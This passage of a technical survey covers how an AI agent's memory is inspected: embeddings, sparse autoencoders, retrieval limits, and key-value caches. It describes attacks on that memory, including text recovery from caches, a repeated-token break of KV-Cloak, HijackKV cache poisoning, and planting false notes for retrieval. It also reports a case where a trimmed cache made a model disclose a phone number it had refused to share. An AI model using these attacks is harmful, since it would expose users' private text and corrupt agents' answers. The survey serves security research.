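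Training doesn't tie the meaning "prohibited" to the third number in this example, because the scores and the loss depend only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. For example, turning the first and third axes by 45 degrees makes the ban (0.59, 0.70, −0.40) and the permission (0.40, 0.70, −0.59), so the difference between the notes is now spread over two numbers.

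An encoder also has to represent far more subjects than its vectors have dimensions. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) invokes the superposition hypothesis that networks pack many rarely used features into fewer dimensions, so each dimension mixes several meanings. The printer note is a crude example of this mixing, because it has a large value on the same axis that separates the ban from the permission.

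### Splitting an embedding into named features

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions instead of reading the axes. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained one on the output of SimLM, a search encoder. It turns an embedding h into a list of feature activations z, then uses z to rebuild the embedding as ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λL_aux

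Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce L. The first term of L is the squared reconstruction error, and the second discourages features from going permanently unused. The list z is 32 times as long as the embedding, but the function σ sets all but the largest activations to zero, leaving an average of k features active per text. Without that restriction, the network could copy the embedding and learn no patterns that recur across texts.

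In the three-number example, suppose the feature for emailing the press list has the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the feature for prohibition has the direction (0, 0, 1). The ban is then 0.99 times the first direction plus 0.14 times the second. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder keeps the first, because dropping the second adds only 0.02 to the squared error. The ban and the permission then have identical reconstructions. Real autoencoders keep more features, but their training also favors dropping small components first, however much those components matter to the agent.

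Park and colleagues trained on about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. To name a feature, they collected the passages that activated it most and asked a language model to summarise what those passages had in common. For a passage about wages and house prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was labelled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". An inspector can learn the passage's topic from this label, but not the price of a house.

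They checked the features by showing a language model ten passages, nine that strongly activated a feature and one that did not, and asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They also replaced every embedding with its reconstruction and ran the search again. The search score in the table, MRR@10, averages one divided by the rank of the correct passage and counts zero if that passage is not in the top ten.

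| Active features per text (k) | Search score | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.411 | not applicable |
| 32 | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 76.4% |

The reconstructions keep 80% to 90% of the search score, and the settings that keep more have features that are harder to tell apart. The correct passage still appears in the top thousand results at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.6% before reconstruction. But an agent that reads three to ten notes depends on the top ranks, where the loss is larger.

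Annotators also used the feature names to predict which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, and were right 90% to 94% of the time. Many of these choices would be easy without the features, because the higher-ranked passage was often the better answer. A harder test paired an official answer that SimLM ranked outside its top thousand with a passage ranked within it. Annotators still picked the higher-ranked passage 92% of the time, which is good evidence that the features help explain the encoder's mistakes.

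Park and colleagues then discarded the embeddings and searched by features alone, giving rare features more weight. With about 65 features per passage, this scored 0.368, about twice the 0.183 scored by BM25, a standard keyword search method. An operator could therefore build a searchable index entirely from named features, with a search score about a tenth lower than with the embeddings. The names can be strange. For example, a feature that helped match a query about the start of autumn was called "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends".

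### Explaining a match and steering a search

The features that a query and a passage share may be too vague to explain why they match. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Marx's account of profit and a passage on surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found two shared features, one for explanations of economic theory and one for detailed explanations in general. Xetrieval first passes the passage's vector through three small networks, which approximate the vectors of a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers. With these vectors, it found shared features for wage labour, surplus value and income distribution.

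Two of those three features were inactive in the document's own vector, so it was unclear whether they had anything to do with the real score. Cai and colleagues tested such features by removing their directions from the original vector and scoring it again. Similarity to the query fell on average in all seven text collections, and it fell more than when they removed the same number of ordinary features. Removing document features that the query did not share raised similarity overall. This is fairly strong evidence that the shared features matter as a group, but it does not show that each feature is named correctly.

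Steering uses the same features to change what a search returns. In the three-number example, raising the query's third value from 0.02 to 0.30 strengthens the "prohibition" feature. After rescaling the query to length 1, the ban scores 0.98 and the permission 0.90, so the ban now ranks clearly first. The printer note's score also rises, from 0.19 to 0.44, because its vector points partly in the same direction.

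Cai and colleagues tested steering on real searches. They used 30% of the queries to choose features that matching pairs tend to share, then tested on the rest. Strengthening those features maintained or improved results in most collections, and weakening them made results worse. The exception was a set of short tweets on varied subjects. Cai and colleagues also warn that a new language or specialised field may require retraining the whole system.

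### Finding word matching inside an encoder

Activation patching can locate the part of an encoder that produces a given effect. A researcher runs the encoder on two nearly identical texts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the score changes. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used this method in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* to find how the encoder TAS-B registers repeated query words. TAS-B has six layers, each with 12 attention heads that calculate attention separately.

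1. They took the query "average snowfall nyc" and a document about snowfall in New York. They added the word "snowfall" to the end of one copy and the filler word "a" to another, so that both had the same length.
2. They ran TAS-B on both copies and saved the activations and scores.
3. They ran the filler copy again, but replaced the output of one attention head with the saved output from the "snowfall" copy.
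4. They calculated how much of the score difference this one replacement restored.

*Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) writes that last measure as:

impact = (patched score − filler score) / (score with added word − filler score)

An impact of 1 means the replacement restored the full effect of the added word, and 0 means it restored none of it. Chen and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of four heads restored more than the full effect. The two earliest of these heads connect the added word to other copies of it in the document. In the last two layers, the information moves to a special token at the start of the text, whose final vector becomes the embedding.

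This explains only part of how TAS-B ranks documents. The four heads had a large effect on documents that already ranked near the top for a query and almost none on those near the bottom. The researchers had also picked the 100 queries for which the extra word changed scores most. When they removed query words instead of adding them, no head stood out.

van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the work and found three of the four heads. Those heads raised the score when the extra word came at the end of the document but had a negative effect when it came at the beginning. The two researchers also found that each further copy of a word tends to add less, with gains below 0.5% after ten copies, so stuffing a note with keywords has limited benefits.

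Such neat results probably won't hold for other encoders. *MechIR* (2025) reports that no single head stood out in an encoder that processes queries and documents separately, as vector search requires. Several heads did respond consistently in a cross-encoder, which reads the query and document together and is usually too slow to search a whole store.

### Short, early and literal matches

Fayyaz and colleagues measured several biases in retrieval encoders that an inspector could use to predict rankings without examining the encoders' internals. For each bias, they built 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The encoders gave higher scores to documents that put the answer first, contained little else, repeated the name from the query, or spelled that name exactly as the query did.

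The next test combined these biases. It compared a document that repeated the name from the query but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer between two sets of four unrelated sentences. Eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, since the unrelated sentences came from a different article, but an agent's notes on a long meeting could easily mix subjects in the same way.

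Such errors can carry over into the reader model's answers. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the favoured document, the retrievers preferred it every time. A language model given this document did 34% worse than one given no document.

This may be partly because one vector has to summarise the whole text, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the preference for early words comes from the MS MARCO dataset, whose documents begin with their titles. An operator who wants the agent to find the ban on emailing the press list should probably save it as a separate short note that starts with "press list". An attacker can use the same method to make the agent more likely to retrieve a false note.

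### What vectors of a given length can return

Even an ideal encoder cannot make every combination of notes retrievable if its vectors are too short. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many numbers a vector needs so that, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query returns exactly that set. They require each document in the set to score at least 2γ above every document outside it, where γ is called the margin. The vector length d must then satisfy:

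d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. In the proof, each set needs its own query vector, and the margin forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits the number of query vectors, and therefore the number of sets.

A store of 10,000 notes that returns five at a time has about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible result sets. With a margin of 0.1, the formula requires at least 18 numbers per vector, far fewer than the 1,536 in a common commercial embedding. The true requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly, without an encoder or any text, and needed more than 18 numbers to make every pair from 100 documents retrievable, where the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that vectors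 of 768 numbers can do this for up to about 1.7 million documents.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They proved that the best possible margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), and that the vector length needed to achieve it grows only in proportion to k log n, where n is the number of documents in the collection. For sets of 100 from a large collection, the best margin is therefore about 0.05, and no vector length can provide 0.1. Weller and colleagues' most alarming figures, such as 425 numbers per vector for sets of 100 from a million documents, assume a margin of 0.1, so they are weak evidence that longer vectors would help.

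Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Its documents list things that people like, and its queries take the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each query, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly all pairs from 46 documents. With 50,000 documents in the store, the leading encoders struggled to find 20% of the answers in their top hundred results. BM25 was nearly perfect, although it did worse than most encoders on a version with synonyms. When the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 46 relevant documents and all the queries as text, it answered every query correctly.

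Vector length does not explain these failures, because Weller and colleagues found that vectors of 12 numbers are enough to cover every pair from the 46 documents. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the stored document vectors fixed on 20 datasets and calculated a good query vector for each query directly from the known answers. These query vectors found at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly all the datasets. Trained query encoders rarely found more than 50%, even after further training on similar queries. Good query vectors therefore usually existed, but the encoders did not produce them.

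An inspector can use Wikum and colleagues' method to test a particular store. Suppose the store contains both the ban and Maria's later approval, and the agent should always see them together. The inspector can search for a query vector that returns both. Finding one proves that the pair is retrievable, but not that the encoder will produce that vector from a real question. Weller and colleagues say they cannot use their theory to identify in advance which kinds of combination will fail. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) addresses a narrower question and reports that simple classifiers can predict which named entities a retriever tends to miss.

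### Describing and altering vectors in words

An inspector can train a language model to answer questions about a vector, as an alternative to listing its features. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts. A small two-layer network, called an adapter, converts the embedding into a vector that Llama-3.1-8B can take in place of a word. A user can then prompt the model for a plain summary of the trial, its results section, or five differences between two trials. The team trained the adapter and the language model on five kinds of task, using about 190,000 abstracts.

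The test of ctELM compared the embedding of each original abstract with the embedding of ctELM's reconstruction. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best version of Vec2Text. The abstracts averaged 304 tokens, much longer than the texts Vec2Text usually handles, and ctELM's language model is also much larger than Vec2Text's. High similarity is only weak evidence of accuracy here, because the ban and the permission in the three-number example have a similarity of 0.96.

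Ondov and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of two trials and had ctELM write an abstract for the result. Two medically trained members of the team tried to tell these invented abstracts from real ones. They mistook ctELM's abstract for the real one in 44% of 50 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For Vec2Text the figure was 2%, although it had the easier task of reconstructing real trials. The test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since an average of two trials has no correct abstract. An inspector is more likely to be misled by a fluent but wrong description than by an obviously garbled one.

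The test of altered vectors reveals more about what the embedding holds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate embeddings of trials on men from those of trials on women, which gave them a direction for sex. They found a direction for age the same way, with trials on children and on older adults. As they added more of a direction to a trial's embedding, the participants in ctELM's abstracts gradually changed, until nearly all had switched. The rest of the abstract also changed somewhat at the strongest settings. Ondov and colleagues consider models like ctELM specific to the texts and tasks they were trained on, so someone inspecting an agent's notes would have to train a new one.

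### Replacing an encoder

Operators sometimes switch to a newer or cheaper encoder. If the new vectors have the same number of dimensions as the old ones, the database will compare new queries with old notes and return results without an error. But the scores will be meaningless, because separately trained encoders generally place the same text in unrelated directions. The operator has to embed every note again, which is possible only if the text was kept. If only the vectors remain, they can be translated approximately into the new encoder's space.

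Changing the encoder also means redoing most of the explanatory work. Sparse autoencoders, feature names, steering directions and adapters like ctELM all depend on how one encoder arranges texts, and patching results refer to heads in one network. The preferences for short and early matches may well persist, since Fayyaz and colleagues found them in several encoders, but their strength would need measuring again.

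An operator can avoid some of this by keeping the stored vectors and retraining only the query encoder to match them. The names given to the stored notes' features then still apply, but the same question may return different notes than before. The simplest check is to run a log of past queries through the old and new systems and read the notes that only one of them returns.

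## Key-value caches computed from text

A key-value cache keeps far more detail about a note than a single embedding does. Anyone who has the model's weights and an unaltered cache can usually recover the exact text. Recovery becomes harder if the operator has deleted part of the cache or rounded its numbers coarsely. Even with the exact text, an inspector does not know how the model will act on it.

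### What each layer holds

In models such as Llama-3.1-8B, a first-layer value depends only on the token. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, write it as:

v(t) = W_V N(E[t]) + β

E[t] is the vector that the model stores for token t, N rescales it, and W_V and β are weights. The word "Thursday" therefore has the same first-layer value in every conversation. Its first-layer key also depends on its position in the text. From the second layer upward, its key and value also depend on the earlier tokens.

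### Why systems keep caches

Reusing a cache saves the time needed to process a long prompt again. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CachePrune* that, for a 10,000-token input to the model Mistral-7B, the wait for the first word of an answer could be 14 times as long without reuse.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use prefix reuse. When a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the system reuses the stored entries up to the first token that differs. These entries are the same as the ones the model would recompute, so reuse does not affect the answer. Position-independent reuse is approximate but works wherever a stored chunk of text appears. The system recomputes the entries for a small share of the tokens (15% in one system) to fit the new context.

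A cache becomes memory when the system keeps it after the conversation ends. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples assistants that retain a user's profile and past dialogues, and companies that compute caches for their documents in advance.

Sharing caches between customers can leak text even to someone who cannot read the cache. An attacker sends a guess at another customer's prompt, and an unusually fast reply suggests the system already had a matching cache. Wu and colleagues propose sharing only the cache entries for tokens that a privacy filter classifies as harmless.

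### The proof that different prompts give different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) proves that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different internal states. The internal state here is r(s; θ), the vector that a model with weights θ computes at the last token of prompt s. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

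1. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and define h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts collide, meaning that they share a vector, exactly when h(θ) = 0.
2. The model combines smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, so h is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper.
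3. A single choice of weights for which the vectors differ rules out "zero everywhere". Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in which an attention head copies the first mismatched token to the last position.
4. Random starting weights therefore miss the thin set with probability one. Gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a whole region onto a thin set, so the weights still miss it after any finite number of steps.

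There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. A developer can still force a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

The team also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest last-token vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token. This gave 343 billion pairs per model, and again none collided.

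The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A last-token vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. This means there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible vectors, so some of those prompts must produce the same vector. Most of those prompts are gibberish. A full cache avoids this limit because it grows with every token.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

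The same paper presents SipIt, a procedure that recovers a prompt from its hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. It relies on the state at each position depending only on the tokens up to that point.

1. The attacker obtains the states for every position at one known layer.
2. They run the model on candidate first tokens until one produces the stored first state.
3. They keep that token and test candidates for the second position after it.
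4. They continue in this way to the end of the prompt.

For the 20-token note about Maria, this takes at most about 2.6 million trials with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 10¹⁰² for trying every text of that length. SipIt needs far fewer in practice because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random tokens. SipIt recovered every token and took 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds for trying candidates in random order. They also tested 50 prompts of 10 tokens on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits. SipIt again recovered every token and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, although it took about nine minutes on average with Llama-3.1-8B.

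SipIt requires the model's weights, the right layer and a nearly unaltered state for every position. If the states for any two candidate tokens are at least Δ apart, SipIt tolerates an error of less than Δ/2 in the stored state. The proof implies that the state at the last position alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of efficiently recovering the text from it for future work.

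### Objections to the injectivity claim

The proof covers the step from a prompt to internal vectors, not the step from vectors to an answer, so two prompts can produce different vectors and still both lead to "yes". Many people dismissed the result as nonsense. According to a review that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of users posted screenshots of ChatGPT giving the same answer to different prompts, which does not contradict the proof. The review makes a fairer criticism of the collision search, calling it a sanity check because no search can cover all prompts and the threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

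von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, asks how far apart the vectors are, since rounding can merge vectors that are close together. Suppose that m is the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors and d is the number of entries in each vector. Rounding to steps of size δ cannot cause a collision if:

δ < m / √d

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, von Strauss found no collisions after rounding the vectors to 8 bits and 1,713 colliding pairs after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. This is compatible with SipIt's success on four-bit models because Nikolaou and colleagues had rounded the weights, not the stored vectors. Von Strauss also rounded crudely, using one scale for a whole layer, so better methods might cause fewer collisions. Von Strauss regards separation between vectors as necessary for recovering text, not as evidence that an attack will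 work.

The proof may have a legal consequence. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights do not contain personal data, because training turns texts into abstract representations. Nikolaou and colleagues answer that this reasoning does not extend to hidden states computed from a user's prompt, and that storing such states is in effect storing the prompt.

### Reconstructing text from a saved cache

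A cache contains keys and values, not the hidden states that SipIt takes as input. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) attacked caches directly, using 1,000 samples from real chats. They warn that services usually encrypt a user's connection but leave the cache unencrypted for speed.

Their first method uses algebra. A value v is the product of an input vector x and a weight matrix, so an attacker may be able to reverse the multiplication:

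x = v (W_Vᵀ)⁻¹

This works for the first layer of the older LLaMA-7B, where the matrix is square. In Llama-3.1-8B, x has 4,096 numbers but the values have only 1,024 across all eight heads, so many different inputs produce the same values. At deeper layers, even a correctly recovered x mixes information from many tokens and matches no entry in the vocabulary.

In the second method, the attacker runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model, as in SipIt, and looks for the one whose cache is closest to the stored cache. Luo and colleagues test likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and accept a candidate whose distance from the stored cache is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. If the right token is the 64th tested, this rule selects it about 92% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would get all 20 tokens of the note right about 18% of the time. An attacker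 who first studies caches of known prompts can set a better threshold.

In the third method, the attacker loads the whole cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the first, middle and last layers, where 100 is a perfect reconstruction.

| Cache from | Attacker's weights | Algebra | Comparison, better threshold | Asking the model |
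|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | same model | 100 / 4 / 6 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same model | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | original Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 0 / 0 | 87 / 12 / 48 | 42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 4 / 6 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 2 |

The comparison method works on any single layer if the attacker has the right weights. The original model's weights still work fairly well on the first layer of a fine-tuned model, but weights from a separately trained model are useless. The algebraic method fails on Llama-3.1-8B, but this gives little protection even at the first layer. Each token has a fixed value vector there, so an attacker can compute the vectors for all 128,000 tokens once and look up the stored ones.

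### Noise and KV-Cloak

Adding noise to a cache damages the model's answers before it reliably hides the text. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, noise cut Llama-3.2-1B's reading-comprehension score from 0.457 to 0.258, but the comparison method with the better threshold still scored 97 to 99 at recovering the text.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 noise settings on single hidden-state vectors. None kept the vectors moderately useful while giving moderate privacy against an attacker who knew the noise's statistical pattern. Under one design, a simpler attacker correctly identified only 7% of prompts, but the better-informed attacker identified all of them. Bell did not test full caches.

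Luo and colleagues instead propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache reversibly in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. Yi and colleagues write the scrambled values as:

C = SP(VM + A)

V contains the block's values, one row per token. S and M are secret matrices, P shuffles the rows in a fresh random order, and A adds a marker that lets the server undo the scrambling. In Luo and colleagues' tests, all three attacks then did no better than chance, and the model's accuracy was unchanged. KV-Cloak took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with 3,021 for the standard encryption they tested. Luo and colleagues argued that an attacker could not try all 16! (about 21 trillion) possible orders.

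Yi and colleagues broke KV-Cloak in November 2026 with a prompt that repeats a single token. This makes all rows of V identical at the first layer, so shuffling them changes only the marker's position, and the attacker sees only 16 versions of the block instead of 21 trillion. Subtracting one version from another cancels the repeated values and exposes parts of the secret matrices. The attacker can then unscramble other users' blocks and look up the tokens.

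The attack recovered every token from 3,000 real chat prompts, but not their order within each block. Even so, it picked the right password, card number or similar item from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. It works only if the attacker can read the cache and the system uses the same secrets for the attacker's prompt and the victim's. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption, which also detects tampering. With either defence, an auditor can still read the cache if the operator shares the secrets.

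### What deletion and rounding remove

Operators shrink caches by evicting entries, which means deleting them, by merging several into one, or by quantising (rounding) the numbers. KVzip chooses what to evict by checking which entries the model uses to reconstruct the text:

1. The model processes the text and produces a full cache.
2. The system gives it the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the same text.
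3. Each key-value pair's score is the highest share of attention that it receives during this second pass.
4. The system keeps the pairs with the highest scores, typically the top 30%, and deletes the rest.

Kim and colleagues reason that if a model can repeat a text from a cache, it should also be able to answer any question about the text from that cache. They found that most of the key-value pairs used for answering questions and summarising are also used for repetition. Keeping 30% of the pairs had little effect on accuracy in most of their 12 test collections. Combined with 4-bit rounding, this cut the cache for a 124,000-token text from 16.3 to 1.2 gigabytes.

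Earlier methods kept the key-value pairs that mattered for the first question, and accuracy on later questions fell even when these methods deleted only 10% of the cache. If a user first asked an agent about the launch date, such a method could keep "Thursday" and lose the ban on emailing the press list.

*EchoPress* (2026) reports that KVzip's second pass takes 2.1 to 2.2 times as long as computing the cache. Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026), in *KV²*, save time by repeating only the tokens that a quick first check marks as informative. With 2% of the cache left, their method beat the next best by more than 40 percentage points on a test with 16,000-token texts. These scores measure correct answers, so they do not establish how much of the exact wording survives.

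Eviction does not necessarily hide a token. Llama-3.1-8B stores 256 key-value pairs per token, one for each of eight heads in each of 32 layers. KVzip scores these pairs separately and leaves the surviving ones unchanged, so a single remaining first-layer value could be enough to look up the token. Luo and colleagues argue that eviction breaks the exact match their comparison method needs, but that asking the model to repeat the content still works. Merging probably obstructs lookup more, because a merged entry need not equal any real token's entry.

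### Predicting effects, tracing and correcting

A complete cache has the same effect as pasting the text into the prompt, so its effect is no easier to predict.

The model may also ignore information that its own states contain. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures this with a ratio:

η = I_used / I_avail

I_avail is the information about the right answer in a hidden state, and I_used is the information about it in the model's choice. When η, the ratio of I_used to I_avail, is near zero, the state encodes the right answer but the model's output does not reflect it. An inspector could therefore recover a ban on emailing the press list, word for word, from the cache of an agent that goes on to email the list anyway.

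A trimmed cache can also affect a model differently from the original text. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a text containing a person's phone number and asked for the number. The model refused to share personal contact information when it had the full cache, but gave the number when only 40% of the cache was kept. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to test the trimmed cache itself rather than rely on tests of the text.

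A cache's provenance is easy to check if the operator has kept the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the weights and the preceding text fully determine each activation. As with embeddings, an auditor can therefore recompute the cache and compare it with the stored one, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

This check matters most for position-independent reuse, because a chunk's entries also depend on whatever preceded it when the model first processed it. *HijackKV* (2026) describes an attack that places specially chosen tokens before a harmless chunk, so that the chunk's entries influence the model's answers when the system reuses them elsewhere. An auditor who reads only the chunk's text would find nothing wrong. Recomputing 10% of the tokens did not stop the attack, which in one test on medical questions produced the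 attacker's chosen answer every time.

To correct a cache, as in the change from Thursday to Friday, the system must recompute the entries from the edit onward; removing words from the transcript is not enough. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model's written reasoning can influence later answers through a reused cache even after the system has discarded the reasoning itself.

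## Key-value caches trained to stand in for documents

A key-value cache trained by gradient descent, rather than computed from a text, can replace a document of several hundred thousand tokens with a few thousand positions. A model that loads the cache can often answer questions about the document as well as if it had the full text. But a trained cache is harder to inspect than a computed one, and it can change the model's answers to questions unrelated to the document.

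### Training a cache on a document

People often ask many questions about the same files, so it can pay to spend computing time once on a small cache and then reuse it. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, named such a cache a Cartridge. They first trained one to predict the document's own text. This cache held the wording almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than a computed cache, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly. Their solution, self-study, trains on conversations about the document instead:

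1. A program cuts the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. It shows the model one chunk with a general request, such as to write a question about it, ask for a summary or think of a practical use for it. The model writes an opening message.
3. A second copy of the model, with the same chunk in its context, replies.
4. The program repeats this until it has tens of thousands of short conversations.
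5. It creates a cache Z with p positions and fills it with the keys and values of the document's first p tokens.
6. The model processes each conversation twice, once with the chunk in its context and once with only Z. Gradient descent changes Z to bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

The last step is called context distillation, and its loss is:

L(Z) = Σ₍ₓ,c₎ Σᵢ D_KL( F(· | c, x₍<i₎) ‖ F_Z(· | x₍<i₎) )

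Here x is a conversation, c is its chunk, and x₍<i₎ is the part of the conversation before token i. F gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and F_Z gives the same model's probabilities with the cache loaded. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities Q is from another set P:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

It is zero when the two are identical. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the numbers in Z change.

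Suppose a chunk contains the ban on emailing the press list, and a conversation asks whether the agent may email that list. With the chunk in context, the model gives "No" a probability of 95% and "Yes" 5%. With the untrained cache, it gives 40% and 60%, and the divergence is 0.70. After training, it gives 90% and 10%, and the divergence is 0.02.

A trained cache's performance depends heavily on its initial values. On LongHealth, a multiple-choice test about fictional patients' records, caches scored 29.9% when they started from random numbers, 51.3% when they started from the computed cache of an unrelated text, and 55.3% when they started from the records' own opening tokens.

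### Savings, and the comparison with an adapter

The caches that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained matched the quality of the full document with 38.6 times less memory on average, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving was about 10-fold for the patient records and up to 100-fold for a set of research papers. Training one cache for Llama-8B took about half an hour on a server with eight H100 processors.

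Their most ambitious test used a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written resources. The book is nearly four times as long as Llama-8B's context limit, and its computed cache would take up about 63 gigabytes. Self-study still works because the model processes only one chunk at a time. With the trained cache, the model scored up to 11 points higher on translating Kalamang into English than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context. The scores use chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference. The trained cache also matched the score from a 60,000-token version of the book that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

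Developers can also store a document in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

Gradient descent trains the adapter's matrices A and B and leaves the model's original weights W unchanged. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared adapters with caches of similar size, training both on the same conversations. On the textbook test, a cache of about 0.6 gigabytes scored 4.5 points higher than the adapter. On the patient records, the best cache scored 55.6% and the best adapter 47.25%.

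The gap was larger on MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the documents. The largest adapter cut the model's score to 45.3%, while a cache of about the same size left it at 54.3%. The paper's main text gives the starting score as 54.7%, but its appendix gives 60.0%. If the appendix is right, even the smallest cache lowered the score by about five points, to 54.7%. An adapter may do more damage because it changes how the model processes every token, whereas the model can attend only weakly to a cache. However, Eyuboglu and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

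### Why there may be no text to recover

Most methods for recovering text from a computed cache look for a text whose cache matches the stored numbers, but a trained cache may not match any text. In the first layer, a computed value must match some token's fixed vector, while gradient descent can move a trained value anywhere. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) makes a similar point about every layer, where computed values are confined to a subspace but trained values can point in any direction. The proof that different prompts give different internal states does not help here, because it covers only states that some prompt produces.

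Several different trained caches can stand in for the same document. On LongHealth, caches that started from the patient records and from an unrelated text scored only four points apart after training, although the numbers stored in them probably differed widely. An inspector therefore cannot confirm which document a cache holds by training a second cache and comparing the stored numbers.

An inspector can still load the cache and ask the model to repeat the document. This should work well on a cache trained to predict the document's text, though such a cache handles other questions badly. The result is less certain for a self-study cache, even though it has enough space to hold the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,048 positions take up 256 MiB, over 100 times the size of the Kalamang textbook as text.

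### Whether keys route and values store

*Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* (Diaz, 2025) was the first study of how these caches work internally. Diaz trained a cache on the patient records, saved it every 96 steps, and measured how far its key and value vectors had rotated. The values often rotated about ten times as far as the keys and kept rotating late in training. Diaz concluded that the keys act as stable routers that direct queries to the right positions, and that the values carry the compressed document.

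To test this, Diaz combined the values from the patient-records cache with keys from a cache trained on a different text. For two Llama models, that text was a company's financial report. For Alibaba's Qwen3, it was the source text of the original Cartridges paper. The table shows how many of 200 five-option patient questions the models answered correctly. The last column gives the overlap expected if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated.

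| Model | Original keys | Swapped keys | Correct both times | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

Diaz reports a loss of 4 to 5% for the Llama models and 7% for Qwen3. The losses calculated from the counts are 4, 1.5 and 7 percentage points, in the order of the table.

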